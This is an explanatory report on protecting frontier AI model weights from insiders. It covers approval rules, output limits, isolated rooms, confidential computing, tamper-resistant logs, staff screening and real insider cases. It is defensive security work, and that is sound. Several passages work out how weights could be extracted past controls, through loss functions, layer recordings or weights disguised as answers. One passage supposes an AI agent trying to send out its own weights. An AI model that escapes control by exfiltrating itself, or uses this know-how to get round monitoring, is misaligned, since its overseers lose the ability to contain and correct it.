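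Choosing the approver at random makes conspiracy harder. In a group of 20, an engineer with one accomplice has a 1 in 19 chance of being assigned the accomplice. But a randomly chosen approver may know too little about the engineer's work to judge the request. For the riskiest actions, the company could require one approver who knows the work and another chosen at random from a different team.

### Delay and careless approval

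Two-party control takes two people's time, and an approver must always be available. A company that allows repairs at night needs a second qualified person on call. If it cannot afford one, staff will look for ways around the rule, such as leaving an approver's key with a colleague.

RAND acknowledged that its SL3 security review might cause significant delay. The 24-hour wait at SL4 could be dangerous if engineers discover a flaw in the code that protects the weights, because they couldn't repair it until the wait ended. The company could shut down the affected interface during the wait. This would interrupt some work, but it would avoid granting an exemption from review when an intruder might be trying to exploit one.

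Approvers also become careless when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's February 2026 report gives evidence of this from a related task, in which an AI coding tool often asks staff to approve a command before running it. Anthropic found that this review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request, probably because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

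Approvers may take more care over requests for access to weights because these are rarer and more serious. But almost all of these requests will also be honest, and a thief will write one that looks like ordinary work. Reducing the number of requests would help approvers stay attentive.

A company can measure how careless its approvers are by having its security team submit test requests that a careful approver would refuse. If approvers accept 10 out of 50, the measured rate is the one in five used in the table. If they accept none, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Approvers who know that some requests are tests also have a reason to read each one.

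### Administrators of the approval system

An administrator of the approval system may be able to bypass its rules by marking a request as approved, reducing the number of required approvals from two to one, or creating an account for a fictitious colleague. The approval rule is therefore weak if one administrator can change it alone, even if it binds every researcher.

The company can limit administrators' power to fake approvals by having each approver sign the request with a private key on a hardware device. The system that grants access to the weights then checks for two valid signatures from different people. An administrator who edits the approval records does not get access that way, because the signatures will be missing.

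The administrator could still add a false approver's key to the list that the system trusts. Changing that list, or the program that checks the signatures, should therefore take two people. RAND's SL3 rule on sensitive code should already cover the program. Resetting an approver's login or issuing a replacement key should also take two people, since someone who could do either alone could act as the second person.

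Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends internal controls or monitoring that would restrict even a company's chief executive and most privileged technical employees if they tried to get round its rules on how staff may use its models. The recommendation applies once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. Anthropic offers it as a goal for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

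## Limits on copying that bind authorised staff

An engineer who can read the weights as an ordinary file can also copy that file, even if a colleague has approved the session. A company can prevent this by letting staff use the weights only through systems that never release the whole file. Staff can then question the model, train it further or experiment on it, but cannot take a copy. The restriction applies to staff at every level, including the head of research.

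At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND requires that even authorised users be unable to read any copy of the weights directly. It suggests three designs that would meet this requirement: reviewed functions, a server with limited output, and an isolated room. A company's security team may reject some of these or add others, but every copy of the weights needs at least one approved design, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy to steal the model.

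### Reviewed functions

Reviewed functions limit staff to certain kinds of request to the system that holds the weights, each of which the security team has certified as difficult to abuse. Customers already use models this way, sending text and receiving text, and staff who test a model's answers seldom need more.

Training a model further requires more access, and RAND suggests two extra functions for trusted researchers. One takes an input in numerical form and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other takes a desired change in those results and returns the corresponding change in the input. With these functions, a researcher could identify which words in a prompt most affected an answer. The researcher could not see the results from the model's middle layers, look up any of the weights, or run their own programs alongside them.

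Certifying a function requires more than checking that it doesn't copy the file. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which a researcher can call repeatedly. A 1-terabyte model stored as 16-bit numbers has 500 billion weights, so a program making 100,000 calls a second would collect them all in 58 days.

RAND's other, less obvious example is the loss function, a formula used in training to score how far the model's output is from the desired one. If engineers can supply any formula and see the score, they can write one whose score reveals a chosen weight. Reviewers therefore have to work out what someone could learn from millions of calls to a function, including calls its designer never intended.

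Reviewed functions suit people who do the same few things every day. They frustrate a researcher with a new idea, who may have to wait for someone to write and review a new function before testing the idea.

### Any code, with limited output

Researchers can have much more freedom if the company restricts what leaves the server instead of what runs on it. RAND describes a server with two connections. One accepts only uploads of code and data, and the other returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. A researcher can run any program and inspect any weight, but large results have to stay on the server. At that rate, a 100 KB chart takes 15 minutes to download, and a 1 TB model would take 285 years.

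In this design, the limit works even if nobody recognises a theft. If an engineer encrypts the weights or disguises them as charts, they still leave the server at 400 KB an hour. The server must confine the uploaded code, because a program with another route to the network would bypass the limit.

The burden on honest researchers depends on where they analyse their data. If each layer of a model produces 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token, recording 100 layers for a 1,000-token document produces about 3.3 gigabytes (GB). RAND gives the example of a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher, so taking this recording off the server would use more than three months' quota. If the researcher analyses the recording on the server and takes out only a 100 KB chart, the chart uses a ten-thousandth of one month's quota. RAND notes that companies may need to develop better tools so that researchers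 don't use up their quotas by accident.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and that a company could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to that work. The supporters seem right about work that people can do on the server. The opponents have a better case where a team's existing tools are built to download everything first, because those tools would need rebuilding.

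### An isolated room

Engineers in an isolated room can run any code on the weights and see unlimited output. The room's computers have no connection to outside networks, and their USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled. The company must also stop people from carrying storage devices in or out.

This design relies on people being unable to take much away in their heads or on paper. A printed page of 3,000 characters can hold about 1.5 KB of weights, so a 1 TB model would fill more than 600 million pages. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold the whole model. If a guard misses one card and its owner finds a working port, the owner can take the whole model in one evening, whereas a faulty output limit might only double the rate of a very slow leak.

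RAND expects that it will become harder to be sure nobody is carrying a digital device. At SL4, it would remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines, and remove USB ports or fill them with glue. It would also run software inside the protected area that tries to copy itself and contact the internet, so that the security team finds any opening before a thief does. At SL5, staff would inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, hidden electronics and replaced cables.

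RAND considers the isolated room promising for the most flexible research, but more expensive and harder to expand. Researchers have to travel to it, and while inside they cannot search the web, install a missing software package or use an AI assistant that runs elsewhere.

### How many people may have each kind of access

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows at most 100 people to run their own code with limited output, and at most 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network. At most 20 may have the ability to copy the weights, and each full copy needs separate approval. RAND sets no numerical limit on users of the reviewed functions. The public can use the simplest function indirectly, but only people with a concrete need should get access to the more flexible ones.

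If the groups didn't overlap, 170 people could have one of these kinds of access. That is far more than the "low tens" some of RAND's experts wanted, but only the 20 could make a full copy by permitted means. This is why RAND argued that restricted interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity. A company can let a large research department study a model without trusting each member with the file.

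If 50 researchers each run ten AI agents, and every agent has its own account and quota, 550 accounts can take data out instead of 50. Agents should therefore share the quota of the person they work for, even if they have their own accounts.

### Why the limit has to apply to everyone together

RAND suggests combining the quota of 1 GB a month per account with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 83 years to remove a 1 TB model. Researchers using all 50 accounts together could remove 50 GB a month and would finish in 20 months.

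A thief may not need the whole file. Rounding a model's 16-bit numbers to 4 bits cuts a 1 TB file to 250 GB, and the model often still works fairly well. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might have dangerous abilities. A quarter of the 4-bit file would be 62.5 GB.

| What the thief takes | One account at 1 GB a month | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month | A shared limit of 10 GB a year |
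|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 16-bit (1 TB) | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| Whole model, 4-bit (250 GB) | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit model (62.5 GB) | 5 years | about five weeks | 6 years |

The last column uses another of RAND's examples, in which total output per year stays below 1% of the size of the weights, or 10 GB for this model. The 50 quotas add up to 600 GB a year, 60 times that limit. Individual quotas that look strict can therefore make a very loose limit for the group.

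Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who takes over the company's login system, or the software that manages its laptops, might be able to use all 50 of their accounts. The company should therefore first limit the total amount of data that may leave, then divide that limit among the accounts.

Dividing 10 GB a year among 50 people gives each about 17 megabytes (MB) a month. RAND estimates that people read at most about 100 bits a second. Someone reading at that speed for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, would get through about 8 MB, so the smaller quota is enough for results that people read themselves. It would still be awkward for anyone who needs images or raw data.

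RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, the total falls to 1 GB a year and each person's share to 1.7 MB a month. Researchers would notice that limit, and some would ask for more. If the company grants an increase, it should take the amount from someone else's share, or the total will gradually rise.

The total also has to include data sent out from every copy of the weights. One server that releases 400 KB an hour can send out 3.5 GB a year, which is within the 10 GB limit. Three such servers together exceed it, even if the engineers who run each one follow the rule.

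Output limits work less well for small models. One person with a 1 GB monthly quota could copy out a 10 GB model in ten months, and RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop being practical if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. Output limits also do little against distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the original's answers. One gigabyte of text contains roughly 250 million tokens, which could be useful for training even though it includes none of the weights. SL3 therefore also requires monitoring for queries that look like distillation.

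### Limits that an administrator cannot change

If software enforces an output limit, the software's administrator can usually raise it. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example through cables that can carry only a small amount of data. To raise that limit, someone has to enter the data centre and replace the cable, in front of guards and, if the company follows RAND's rules, only with further approval.

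The SL4 limit covers every continuous connection out of the protected area, including the one that carries answers to customers. RAND's example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a 1 TB model, that is about 1.6 KB, or perhaps 400 tokens, per second. A popular chat service would need many protected areas, each with its own copy of the model.

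RAND sets this limit for each protected area separately. If twenty areas each released data equal to 5% of the model's size in a year, the total would equal the size of the whole model, and an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different part from each. A company with many areas therefore needs a lower limit for each, or a way to detect when several are sending unusual data at once.

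At SL5, a completely isolated network may release no more than 50 GB a month by any means, including paper and disks. That is 600 GB a year, the same as the 50 researchers' combined quotas, so this limit alone would protect a 1 TB model poorly. RAND also says that several people must review and approve each removal, removals should be rare, and each storage device must be too small to hold more than a hundredth of the weights.

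### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, a measure it calls egress bandwidth controls. When Anthropic announced these controls in May 2025, it said they were the most specific to protecting model weights of its more than 100 security controls. Security systems can detect and block the unusually large transfer that a theft would require.

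Anthropic described these controls in 2025 as preliminary and experimental. It expected the limits to fall over time until even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. The work had already been useful in another way, because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow.

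The faster a company notices a theft, the higher the copying limit it can allow its staff. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the 62.5 GB version of a model in 50 seconds. If the company needs three days to notice, the limit has to be below about 240 KB a second. If it needs 67 days, the average time to contain an insider incident in the Ponemon Institute's 2026 report, the limit has to be below 11 KB a second.

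In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the controls make copying multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. That claim is more modest than its 2025 goal, and Anthropic published no figure for the limit. It also reported another control that prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. Without this control, an engineer might copy the file to another account within the same cloud and download it from there at their own pace.

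Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers weight security as one of several "blocking interventions" in an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. Output limits restrict AI agents as well as people, so an agent that tried to send out its own weights would run into the same limit as its user.

Anthropic presented the 2025 controls as a step towards keeping the weights on isolated networks if that became necessary. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's safety plans, lists a related project from February 2026. The company proposed to build a very small imitation of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, and to measure the effect on productivity.

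According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company's view of isolated networks changed during the year. In May, after early discussions, it was sceptical that they were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the project's first deadline from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements.

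By 19 October, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under these conditions, listed the controls it would need, and begun putting them into use. It planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. Most of the effort went into running real work in the prototype to learn how much productivity would fall, but Anthropic gave no figure. It had not focused on the physical security an isolated system needs to keep memory cards out.

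A system that answers customers cannot be completely isolated, because text has to go in and out. Someone who controlled the server could use that channel to send out weights disguised as answers. Anthropic built another prototype to reveal whether an attacker had altered or replaced a model, by checking whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It might also help detect disguised weights, because it should flag text that the model would never have produced.

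### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator with full control of the server can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. The administrator can still restart the machine but cannot see what the protected part contains.

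RAND's SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing, with conditions. The chip must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It may run only code that the company has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the answer, but must have no way to output the weights or the key. The protected part of the machine must also withstand physical tampering.

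This would remove much of the power that makes administrators dangerous. An infrastructure engineer with root access, or a cloud provider's technician, could repair the server without being able to read the weights, so nobody would need to decide whether to exempt either of them from a rule against reading them.

The power to copy the weights would move to the people who approve and sign the code. If one engineer alone can get any program signed, they can have the chip run one that writes out the weights. Use of the signing key therefore needs at least the two-person approval that SL3 requires for sensitive code.

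RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use, and the versions available on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Two years later, most of the work still remained to be done. When Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank priorities for AI security, implementing confidential computing came fourth in importance.

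Anthropic's plans also suggest that full adoption of confidential computing is some way off. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a possible project to analyse whether it could use the technology throughout a model's development, but in April it chose two other projects. A company might reasonably start with the servers that handle customer requests, since they run the same program all day. Research code changes constantly, so auditing and signing every version would slow the work down.

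### Hardware that never releases the weights

In its SL5 benchmark, RAND proposes a more ambitious device, a hardware security module that would hold an entire AI model and do the model's calculations inside a tamper-proof case. Banks and the organisations that certify websites already keep their most important encryption keys in hardware security modules, which will use a key on request, for example to sign a document, but will not reveal it.

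The device would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. Its circuits would enforce these limits, so neither an engineer who could sign new software nor an order from the chief executive could make it release the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than the other approaches in its study, because no person or group could reach the weights except through a few predetermined operations. Someone could still misuse those operations, for instance by asking the model for harmful advice.

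The device is much harder to build than a module for keys, because a key fits easily on one chip, whereas a frontier model needs many chips that exchange data at high speed. RAND left open how modules could copy weights to one another when a company needs more capacity, and how they could stay synchronised during training. Fine-tuning could also expose the weights, since a researcher might work them out from the numbers that the device returns. If initial training cannot take place inside the modules, the company would have to train the model on an isolated network and load it into the modules there.

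In 2024 RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. Gekker and colleagues ranked designing and building a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance. Today, a company that wants to restrict its own staff has to rely on reviewed functions, output limits and isolated rooms.

### Why researchers will ask for exemptions

Many tools that researchers already use do not fit any of the three SL3 designs. RAND notes that these include popular software for debugging and interpretability research, because it gives users full access to the weights.

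Interpretability researchers normally need direct access to a model's weights. A researcher may want to know which part of a model becomes active when it gives a false answer, and whether the answer changes if that part is switched off. The usual tools load the model into the researcher's own program, where every weight is available as an ordinary number. The researcher can then examine or change any weight, or save them all to a file with one more line of code.

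Debugging can require the same access. If a training run suddenly starts producing nonsense, an engineer may need to search the weights for damaged values without knowing where to look. A reviewed function that returns only the final layer's results would be little help.

Researchers often have a better argument for an exemption than administrators do. An administrator can restart a server or replace a damaged file without reading the weights, but an interpretability researcher may need to examine them to do the job. A researcher's request may also be hard to refuse if the research is meant to make the model safer. A large research department will make many such requests.

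An exemption for an interpretability program also extends to everyone who can run or modify it. Such programs tend to depend on a lot of outside code, any of which could be malicious. SL3 calls for as little outside code as possible near the weights, and RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the stricter review at SL4.

Some of the work can move to restricted systems. Researchers can develop a method on a small or publicly available model and use the valuable one only for the final experiment. The company can also run the interpretability program on the server with limited output, so the researcher examines the weights there and takes out only a chart.

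Another possibility is a reviewed function that returns the activity of a chosen layer, but it would also need an output limit. Many layers multiply their input by a table of weights, and someone who records enough inputs and outputs can calculate the table. For a table with 16,384 rows and columns, this takes at least 16,384 recordings, whose outputs alone contain as many numbers as the table. An output limit would therefore slow this kind of theft at least as much as it slows direct copying.

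When a tool needs unrestricted access, a researcher can use it unchanged in an isolated room. For a frontier model, the room has to connect to an isolated cluster with enough chips to run the model, which makes the room expensive to build and leaves those chips unavailable for other work. A company without such a room has to choose between delaying the research and exempting the researcher.

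## Logging and monitoring of administrators

A company that exempts a researcher from its copying limits can still log what the researcher does. The log does not stop anyone from copying the weights, but the company can use it to detect a theft and identify the account used. The log is only useful if the thief cannot change it, but administrators can usually change the logs of the systems they run.

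When an administrator with root access copies a file of weights, the operating system logs the account, the file and the time. The administrator can delete that entry in a text editor, or turn logging off before copying and on again afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that a clever attacker can undo records of tampering kept inside the system. RAND's SL1 benchmark requires a log of which account accessed the weights and when, but does not require the company to protect that log from its own administrators.

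### Keeping logs out of an administrator's reach

A company can send a copy of each log record to a second system that different people run. The copy then survives if an administrator deletes the record from the server's own log. The server has to send each copy immediately. If it sends them every five minutes, an administrator has up to five minutes to delete a record before the server copies it.

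The two groups of administrators must also be separate, because an engineer with administrator rights on both systems can edit both logs. If the systems share a login system, whoever runs it can do the same by resetting a log administrator's login.

The log system's own administrators could still alter its records. At SL2, RAND therefore calls for storing the record of every sensitive interaction in a "write-but-no-edit" system, which accepts new records but does not let anyone change old ones. Cloud storage services offer something similar by blocking deletion of a file until a set period has passed. But someone with enough control over the cloud account may be able to shorten the period for new records or close the account.

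Software can make edits to a log easier to detect by chaining the records. It includes each record's hash when it calculates the next one, so each hash depends on every earlier record. If someone alters record 500, the hashes from 500 onwards no longer match. An administrator who controls the log could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside auditor, perhaps every hour. The administrator could then change only the past hour's records without being detected.

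At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to protect the logs, for example a data diode, which is a link that physically carries data in only one direction. One design puts a light source at the sending end of a fibre and a light sensor at the receiving end. The logs cross to a network that has no other connections. Even an administrator who controls every server on the sending side cannot edit a record once it has crossed, because they cannot send commands to the network that holds it.

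A data diode sends records in only one direction, so the receiving side can't request a lost record again. The sender should therefore number its records to make gaps visible. Analysts also have to work inside the isolated network to read the logs. A diode doesn't filter out false records, but the company can make falsification harder by having separate teams log the same event on the storage system and on the network equipment. If an administrator falsifies the storage log to hide that they copied the weights, the network log will still contain an unexplained transfer.

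Logging doesn't help if an administrator turns it off before copying the weights, so the company also needs an alarm for missing records. Each server can send a short signal every minute, and the receiving system can alert the security team when two in a row fail to arrive. But if 5,000 servers each stop logging by accident once a year, the team will get about 14 alarms a day and may start to ignore them.

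A safer design blocks staff access to the weights whenever logging stops, so an administrator cannot get unrecorded access by causing a logging fault. The servers can keep answering customers, so the fault does not cause an outage. Changing the access rule should require two people.

### Reviewing the logs

Someone has to read enough of the logs to deter a thief. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes ongoing manual review of a sample of sensitive interactions. If reviewers examine a random 5% of sessions, a thief has a 95% chance of avoiding review when the theft takes one session, but only about a 5% chance when it takes 60. Sampling therefore works best alongside limits on output, which force a thief to take the weights slowly.

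At SL4, software must check every communication in the monitoring logs against a small set of well-understood behaviours and raise an alert about any that does not match. This is difficult to apply to administrators, who do unusual things when they repair unusual faults. If a security team excluded administrators' accounts from the alerts, an intruder who took over one of those accounts would also be exempt. The team could instead compare each alert with the fault report that the administrator was working on.

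RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use. Any access to the file sets off an alert. Many experts believe decoys are ineffective, according to the study. Decoys are probably least effective against the administrators of the storage system, who know where the real copies are, and more useful against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's account and is still looking for the weights.

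### The disclosure at the National Labor Relations Board

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, an IT specialist at the US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), alleged that agency staff had been ordered not to keep records of certain powerful accounts. The accounts were for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. The NLRB handles disputes between employers and workers, and its files include confidential information about people who want to form unions.

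Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) contains a sworn declaration by Berulis, which describes a call on 3 March 2025 in which an assistant chief information officer passed on instructions to make no logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE staff. DOGE was to receive "tenant owner" accounts, with more power than the chief information officer had. Berulis normally had only temporary administrator rights, and could hold the highest available role for at most an hour. The agency had limited roles for auditors, but according to Berulis, using them instead was not open to discussion.

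According to Berulis, someone with a tenant owner account can hide logs from other administrators, send them elsewhere or, in some applications, delete them. Over the following days, Berulis found a network monitoring tool switched off, a large gap in the records, and undocumented changes to login rules. Berulis also saw about 10 gigabytes of data leave the agency's systems, but could not determine which files had left or where they went.

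The declaration also states that the NLRB had too many generic administrator accounts, that nobody reviewed their use, and that the agency lacked advanced tools for detecting insider threats. These weaknesses would make it hard to trace the changes to anyone, whether from DOGE or elsewhere.

Tim Bearese, the NLRB's acting press secretary, told NPR (2025) that DOGE had not requested or received access to the agency's systems, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A White House spokesperson said DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent". The following month, the agency confirmed to FedScoop that its inspector general was investigating (*National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*).

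The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, later examined the accounts of two DOGE staff who joined the NLRB on 16 April 2025, two days after Berulis's disclosure. In *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), GAO reports that it found no sign-ins to those accounts up to 25 July, when the assignment ended. NLRB officials told GAO that DOGE had first contacted the agency on 15 April. GAO left everything before 16 April to the inspector general, so its finding neither confirms nor refutes what Berulis described.

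The NLRB deleted the two staff members' system accounts in August 2025, which prevented GAO from verifying how much access those accounts had. GAO still had the sign-in logs for the network accounts, so a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) overstates the loss when it says the records of what DOGE staff had accessed were lost. For three of the seven systems the pair wanted to use, the NLRB had only verbal requests and no document showing what level of access they had asked for.

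The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to the WIRED article. The alleged order to keep no records remains unproven, and Berulis's evidence for it is what a manager said on the phone. If the NLRB had sent a record of every new administrator account to a system outside its IT department's control, investigators could check whether anyone created such accounts in March 2025.

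### Insider cases at AI companies

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) summarises the evidence. Prosecutors showed that more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers had left the company's internal systems. Ding had uploaded files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, while secretly involved with technology companies in China. The evidence concerned the design of computing systems, not model weights.

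Ding used routine credentials and approved tools, and McConnell does not mention any administrator rights. Prosecutors said that Google detected unusual activity and reported it. A thousand files spread evenly over a year is about three a day, which could pass for ordinary work. To detect a theft at that pace, a monitoring system would have to add up each person's transfers over months, and the company would have to keep its logs that long. If logs expired after 90 days, the company would have lost the record of the first nine months by the time a year-long theft ended.

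xAI has made allegations against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a civil lawsuit. It accuses Li of downloading confidential material about its Grok model before moving to a competitor. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* cites reports that Li allegedly deleted logs to hide this. The article describes trusted employees with legitimate access, not an administrator with special powers, and does not identify the record that led xAI to Li. Employees may need no special rights to delete logs from their own work laptops, so laptops should send their records elsewhere as promptly as servers do.

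In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer on OpenAI's product team, under a law against secretly recording conversations. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Surveillance footage allegedly showed Alfozan, who was not authorised to enter the room, checking behind the television five days later. The complaint also cites questions he allegedly asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms and executives' locations.

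Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that investigators recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors also said they had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. But they told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge then ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond.

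OpenAI has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* The charge does not depend on administrator rights. Staff found the recorder, and investigators then relied on camera footage and records of questions typed into software. Camera administrators could delete such footage, so it needs the same protection as server logs.

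### How often administrators appear in insider cases

None of these three cases establishes that an administrator misused special powers. This is weak evidence that administrators are safe, because a case usually becomes public only if some record survives, and administrators are best able to destroy the records.

Older data suggest that administrators account for a large share of insider sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, examined 49 insider attacks on computer systems in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. System administrators made up 38% of the insiders, and 90% of the insiders had received administrator or other privileged access when hired. Fewer than half still had authorised access at the time of the attack, which suggests that employers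 had often failed to remove every means of access.

The 38% is the share of known saboteurs who were administrators, not the chance that an administrator will turn against an employer. If administrators were a hypothetical 5% of staff at these organisations, they would be over-represented nearly eightfold among the saboteurs, partly because sabotage is easier for people who control the systems. The sample is small and more than 20 years old, and it excludes employees who stole information without damaging anything. These data support close monitoring of administrators and prompt removal of their access, but an AI company cannot use them to estimate how likely administrators are to steal weights.

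### Screening and its costs

Companies also try to identify risky employees before they do harm. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for background checks on all employees, with extensive screening every six months for those who have access to the weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights come under a programme that includes some monitoring and is comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests. At least some forms of these tests seem to deter misconduct, although RAND says it is unclear how well they predict behaviour.

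Even an accurate screening test would mostly flag honest people, because thieves are rare. Suppose that 2 of a company's 1,000 employees plan to steal something, and that a test catches 80% of such people but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 50 honest employees and one or two would-be thieves, so about 97% of the people flagged would be innocent. If the errors were independent from one test to the next, an honest employee who took the test every six months for three years would have a 26% chance of being flagged at least once. A poor result is therefore a reason to check an employee's logs, but not to fire the employee.

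Screening can also damage the trust that employees need to report their concerns. RAND cites a Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues may keep quiet if they expect a report to end someone's career over a misunderstanding. Harsh treatment could also create resentment that outsiders exploit. McConnell notes that criminal groups seek out disgruntled and recently dismissed workers.

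Monitoring affects privacy less when it is limited to work on sensitive systems. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, which deters theft and is fairer than watching them secretly. McConnell would go further and combine technical records with signs such as undisclosed outside businesses or travel that does not fit the person's job. Such signs may be useful, but the company would have to collect information about employees' private lives, and much of it will have an innocent explanation.

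Travel records are especially likely to make employees with family abroad look suspicious. Prosecutors cited Alfozan's connections in Saudi Arabia as a reason to refuse bail, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Alfozan's lawyers argued for release by pointing to 20 round trips there in five years and permanent residence in the United States. The same trips could suggest loyalty to another country or simply show that someone visits relatives and comes home.

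Nationality is a poor shortcut for deciding which administrators to monitor. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that several Trump administration officials regard technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness. William Pernik, a lawyer for the engineer Alfozan, objected to the attention paid to his client's origins. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), adding that national origin is a protected status under American law.

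Pernik's statement goes slightly too far as a description of risk, because some governments threaten people through their relatives. RAND mentions reports that Russia coerced Ukrainian intelligence officers by threatening to kill their families. But nationality is a poor way to find people under pressure, because it would flag thousands nobody has threatened and miss insiders such as Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent who said he spied for money. A company can instead ask everyone with the same access the same questions about debts, threats and outside interests. Employees also need to be able to report pressure without losing their jobs, or they will have a strong reason to hide it.

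The people who run the monitoring also need supervision, because they can read sensitive information about colleagues and may be able to remove their own names from an alert. A second team should review their searches and any accounts they exclude from monitoring. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators how they vet staff and how many people have each level of access. It suggests filing this confidentially, because a public version could help a malicious insider. At SL4, RAND also recommends that developers tell employees whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official of arranging improper access to the weights.

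## How exceptions are requested, granted and ended

Even with good controls, someone at a company will eventually have a sensible reason to ask for an exemption from one. Security teams usually call an exemption granted on request an exception. A company that refuses every request will block useful work and tempt staff to secretly bypass the rules. But if it approves every request that sounds reasonable, its controls may end up applying only to staff who never ask for an exception.

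### Five reasons for exempting staff

Administrators can rightly argue that service will suffer if a control locks out the person who repairs the systems. An emergency account meets this need without exempting the engineer's everyday account. If only one engineer can repair the storage system, the company also has a staffing problem, because it will be in trouble whenever that engineer falls ill, whatever the login rules are. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, includes compulsory holidays and job rotation in the second-highest of its five security levels. Irregularities tend to be discovered when the usual operator is away. Training a second engineer therefore improves continuity and provides a check on the first.

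Slow approval is also a fair complaint. Suppose 20 engineers each make four access requests a day and wait 15 minutes for each answer. Together they lose 20 hours a day, the working time of two and a half people. Exempting them would end the waiting but also remove the checks. An on-call approver who answered within three minutes would keep the checks and cut the lost time to at most four hours a day.

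Some tools don't work under the rules, such as interpretability software that needs every weight, or an old program that cannot handle short-lived credentials. An exception for such a tool should cover only that tool in one place, not everything its user does. It also needs a plan for replacing the tool, or it will last as long as the tool does. Even RAND's SL4 benchmark, which requires a thorough security review before a new application may run on devices with access, makes an exception if "an important business need exists". Most teams could claim such a need, and RAND does not say who should judge the claim.

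Executives sometimes expect exemptions because of their seniority. They travel, work odd hours and lose valuable time when a login fails. Those are good reasons to give them a spare security key and a support line staffed at night, but not to weaken their login. An attacker gains more from an executive's account than from most others and could, for example, use the chief executive's email to give orders in the chief executive's name.

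The last common reason is proven trust. Ten years without an incident is, on its own, weak evidence that an engineer is safe. A person with a 26% chance of stealing something each year would still have about a 5% chance of going ten years without doing so, and an undetected thief also has a clean record. Robert Hanssen, for example, was a spy whom the FBI trusted with highly classified files. A good record also doesn't stop an intruder from taking over the engineer's account, as happened at LastPass.

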